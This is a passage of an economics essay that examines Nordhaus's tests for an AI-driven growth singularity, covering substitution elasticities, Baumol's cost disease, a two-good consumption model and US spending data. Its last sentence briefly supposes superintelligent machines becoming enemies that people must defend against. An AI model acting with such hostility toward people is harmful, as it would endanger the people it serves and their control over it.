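Even a well-measured trend might be a poor guide to a sudden change in what AI can do. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, summarizes the tests as ruling out a singularity before 2100. Its author asked readers whether such tests are a good check on predictions about AI. They are only if σ and h stay near their past values. In Trammell and Korinek's example of a robot that is at first too expensive, σ is one until firms start buying robots, so capital's share doesn't change before then. Extrapolating capital's share would give no date for a singularity, even a year before firms started buying.

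The CES function shows how much the date depends on these two numbers. With a constant workforce, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share grows at (1 − 1/σ) times the growth rate of effective capital. If σ is 1.25, h is 10% and the capital stock grows by 3% a year, capital's share takes about 58 years to rise from today's 47% to 80%. If AI raised σ to 5 and h to 50%, and the capital stock grew by 10% a year, the same rise would take about three years.

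The second set of numbers is extreme. Capital includes buildings and vehicles, which improve by far less than 50% a year, so AI and robots would first have to become a large part of the capital stock. Firms need time to build them, which gives some support to Nordhaus's expectation that a singularity would "flash warning signals" well in advance. But a capital share of 80% might not be one of those signals. In his simulation, that share coincides with 20% output growth because effective capital is by then growing by 25% a year. If effective capital grew by 60% a year, output would already be growing by 28% a year at today's capital share.

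## Substitution in consumption: why it speeds growth only up to a limit

Growth can also accelerate without machines replacing any workers if consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever improves fastest. Nordhaus analyzed this separately from production, as the reverse of a problem that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s.

Baumol's best-known example was the string quartet. Playing a quartet still takes four musicians as long as it ever did, yet their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity rises, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences keep coming anyway, a growing share of spending goes to an activity with no productivity growth, and the whole economy grows more slowly, an effect known as Baumol's *cost disease*. If people instead switch to cheap recordings, spending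 shifts toward the fast-improving sector and growth speeds up, which Nordhaus called *growth euphoria*.

### The two-good model

In Nordhaus's model, people buy two goods, information and handicrafts. A single composite input, most easily thought of as labor, produces both. Its productivity rises at the rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, so the price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h₁ − h₂.

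By the definition of the elasticity of substitution in consumption, ε, people then raise the ratio of information to handicrafts that they buy at the rate ε(h₁ − h₂). Spending is quantity times price, so the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at the rate:

ε(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = (ε − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

If θ is information's share of spending and the number of workers is constant, total consumption grows at the rate:

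g = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂

Workers also move between the two sectors, but this adds nothing to growth, because a worker produces goods of the same value in either one. Growth is therefore a weighted average of h₁ and h₂, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two.

Nordhaus's example uses ε = 1.25, h₁ = 10% and h₂ = 0, with computers as the information good. Computers start at 2% of spending, roughly their share in 2000. The spending ratio rises by 2.5% a year, which brings their share to about 2.6% after ten years. Nordhaus noted that this nearly matches what happened. He also wrote that growth would rise from 1.20% to 1.26% a year, but with h₂ = 0 it rises from 0.20% to 0.26%.

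The table extends the example and adds the case of ε = 0.5. Growth in any year is a tenth of information's share, and consumption is given as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years | Information's share, ε = 0.5 | Consumption, ε = 0.5 | Information's share, ε = 1.25 | Consumption, ε = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.02 | 2.6% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.17% | 1.04 | 6.6% | 1.21 |
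| 100 | 0.014% | 1.04 | 20% | 2.24 |
| 156 | 0.0008% | 1.04 | 50% | 15 |
| 250 | 0.000008% | 1.04 | 91% | 16,500 |

With an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 1.25, information takes about 156 years to reach half of all spending, and growth is then 5% a year. Growth approaches 10% over the following century but never exceeds it. In Nordhaus's production model, with the same elasticity and rate of progress, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. After the same period, growth in the two-good economy is still only about 1%.

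With ε = 0.5, free and unlimited information would raise consumption by only about 4% in total. The economy ends up spending nearly everything on handicrafts, and growth falls to zero.

The model has only one input, so it can't be used to study capital's share of income. If the input is labor, workers receive all income, and real wages grow at the same rate as consumption. An hour's pay always buys the same quantity of handicrafts, and it buys 10% more information each year. The cost disease therefore doesn't make these workers poorer, even when concerts take up most of their budget.

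That depends on everyone earning the same wage. The price of handicrafts follows the average wage, so people whose pay lags behind it can afford fewer and fewer of them. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) argues that the cost disease hurts poorer people most, for reasons connected with rising income inequality.

### Why Nordhaus dropped the demand-side singularity

Nordhaus was right to drop the "demand-side singularity" of his 2015 draft. The two-good model lacks the investment loop that makes growth explosive in the production model, because nothing that people buy helps to produce anything else. A better game console gives its owner more pleasure, but it doesn't speed up the development of the next one. Consumers can only shift their spending between two goods whose rates of progress the model takes as given.

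The distinction is less clear under Nordhaus's practical threshold of 20% a year. If information goods improved by 50% a year and handicrafts not at all, growth would reach that threshold when information took 40% of spending. Growth euphoria could then look like a singularity in the statistics for a long time, although growth would level off at 50%.

### What American consumers have done

Nordhaus tested the demand side with official data on up to 90 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. For several periods, he estimated how changes in each category's share of spending related to changes in its relative price. A positive coefficient means categories lost share as they became cheaper, which indicates inelastic demand. Subtracting the coefficient from one gives a rough value for ε.

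With all periods pooled, the coefficient was 0.19, so ε was about 0.8. Nordhaus concluded that shifts in spending were a weak force for stagnation and had lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The evidence for inelastic demand comes mostly from the early decades. The coefficient was 0.90 for 1948–1969, 0.06 for 1969–1990 and −0.17 for 1990–2013. The last figure would imply an ε of about 1.2, but neither of the two later coefficients differs significantly from zero. The test is therefore inconclusive about whether demand was elastic in the years when households bought computers and went online.

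An average over 90 categories is also a weak test of whether information will take over, because, as Nordhaus acknowledged, a single category with rapidly falling prices would be enough if it eventually absorbed all spending. He therefore looked separately at six categories of information technology from 1990 to 2012 and found no consistent pattern. The relative price of information equipment fell by 21.1% a year while its share of spending rose by 4.7% a year, which suggests an elasticity of about 1.2. The price of video equipment fell by 11.1% a year, but its share fell too. The internet's share grew by 24.7% a year while its price fell by only 5.4%, but much of that growth must have come from households going online for the first time. The share of photographic equipment fell even faster than its price, presumably because phones replaced cameras.

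Nordhaus also assumed that income effects are unrelated to price changes. Suppose people spend a larger share of their budget on private tutoring as they get richer, and tutoring also becomes relatively more expensive. Its share of spending will rise even if people are quite willing to replace tutors with software. Nordhaus's method would attribute the whole rise to the higher price and conclude that demand is inelastic.

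Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, found this pattern in American data. They divided services into "progressive" ones with above-average productivity growth, such as telecommunications and air transport, and "stagnant" ones, such as hospitals, schools and restaurants. From 1947 to 2019, productivity grew by 2.35% a year in progressive services and 0.33% in stagnant ones. The relative price of stagnant services rose throughout the period, and faster after 1970. Their share of spending on services rose until about 1970 and then leveled off. If demand were inelastic, the share should have risen faster after 1970, as the price did.

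Their explanation is that stagnant services are luxuries, while the two kinds of services are elastic substitutes. Rising incomes pushed spending toward stagnant services, and after 1970 their rising prices pushed it back about as strongly. Household surveys support the claim about incomes. Households with 1% more income are estimated to spend between 1.06% and 1.18% more on stagnant services, compared with 1.01% to 1.07% more on progressive ones. The gap is small, but the increase is larger for stagnant services in every version of the estimates.

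Duernecker and colleagues found that substitution between goods and services as a whole is inelastic. This is the standard assumption in the field, for which they cite Ngai and Pissarides (2007). Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whose 2021 model also allows for luxuries and necessities, used a single elasticity below one for all categories. Duernecker and colleagues get a different result within services because they allow the elasticity among services to differ from the one between services and goods.

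Duernecker and colleagues proved that, in their model, stagnant services can come to dominate the economy only if their productivity grows fast enough. If it barely grows, incomes barely grow once these services dominate spending, so demand for them as luxuries stops rising. Meanwhile, their rising relative price pushes people toward progressive services. The cost disease therefore cannot reduce growth to zero in this model.

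In *Baumol's Diseases*, an earlier study of American industries from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus found that shifts toward stagnant sectors had lowered productivity growth by between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method. Duernecker and colleagues estimated that these shifts lowered total factor productivity growth by 0.24 points a year from 1949 to 2019. The loss peaked at 0.48 points in the 1980s and was only 0.13 in the 2010s. They expect it to stay small because goods already make up only a fifth of the economy, so little is left to shift toward services. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease, and Cross-Country Productivity*, Şen (2020) likewise found that the cost disease matters less as countries develop.

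A weaker cost disease is still far from growth euphoria. Even if progressive services made up all spending, growing at their historical rate would mean growth of 2.35% a year. These categories also match Nordhaus's two goods poorly, since data processing and computer systems design count as stagnant services.

### When information explodes but people still want human work

Nordhaus's production model has only one good, so it cannot show what happens if machines produce some things in explosive quantities while people still want others that only human labor can provide. Combining the two models could show this. In the combined model, machines would produce information with an elasticity of substitution in production, σ, above one, while handicrafts would require human labor whose productivity stays constant. Information output would then accelerate without limit, but total consumption would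 do so only if information kept a large enough share of spending.

With ε = 0.5, information's share of spending shrinks as its output grows, so consumption growth does not keep speeding up. Suppose information starts with half of all spending, and its output rises a hundredfold while handicraft output stays the same. Its share falls to 1%. If information output is then doubling every year, it adds only about one percentage point to consumption growth. After a millionfold increase, its share is 0.0001%, and even growth of 1,000% a year would add only a thousandth of a point. If half of all workers originally made information and all of them move to handicrafts, consumption levels off at four times its starting level.

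With ε = 1, information keeps its share and consumption growth rises without bound, though more slowly than growth in information output. Explosive consumption in this economy therefore requires σ above one and ε of at least one. Nordhaus's claim that elastic substitution on either side is enough to raise growth is too strong when people want something only other people can make, because such goods limit consumption much as weak links limit production.

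Measured output could behave differently from consumption. If people kept investing a fixed fraction of their income in machines, the quantity of new machines would still explode, and so would any measure of output that includes them. But most of those machines would only build other machines, and consumers would gain almost nothing, so people would have little reason to keep saving so much.

Inelastic demand would also protect wages. Nearly all consumer spending would go to the people who make handicrafts, so capital's share of income could not approach 100% unless people saved nearly everything. In the model by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, low saving makes harm from robots more likely, and so does consumers' ability to easily replace goods that are hard to automate with goods that are easy to automate. Easy substitution in consumption lets growth continue, but it also weakens demand for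 human work.

Past spending is an uncertain guide to how easy that substitution will be. Before recording, music lovers had no close substitute for a live performance. Recordings gave them one, although some people still pay to attend concerts. AI could provide similarly close substitutes for human teaching or medical care, which would raise ε in a way that earlier data could not reveal. Nordhaus suggested that protecting people from the machines might remain human work even then. He noted that defense already takes about 5% of output, and thought its share might grow much larger if superintelligent machines became enemies too.
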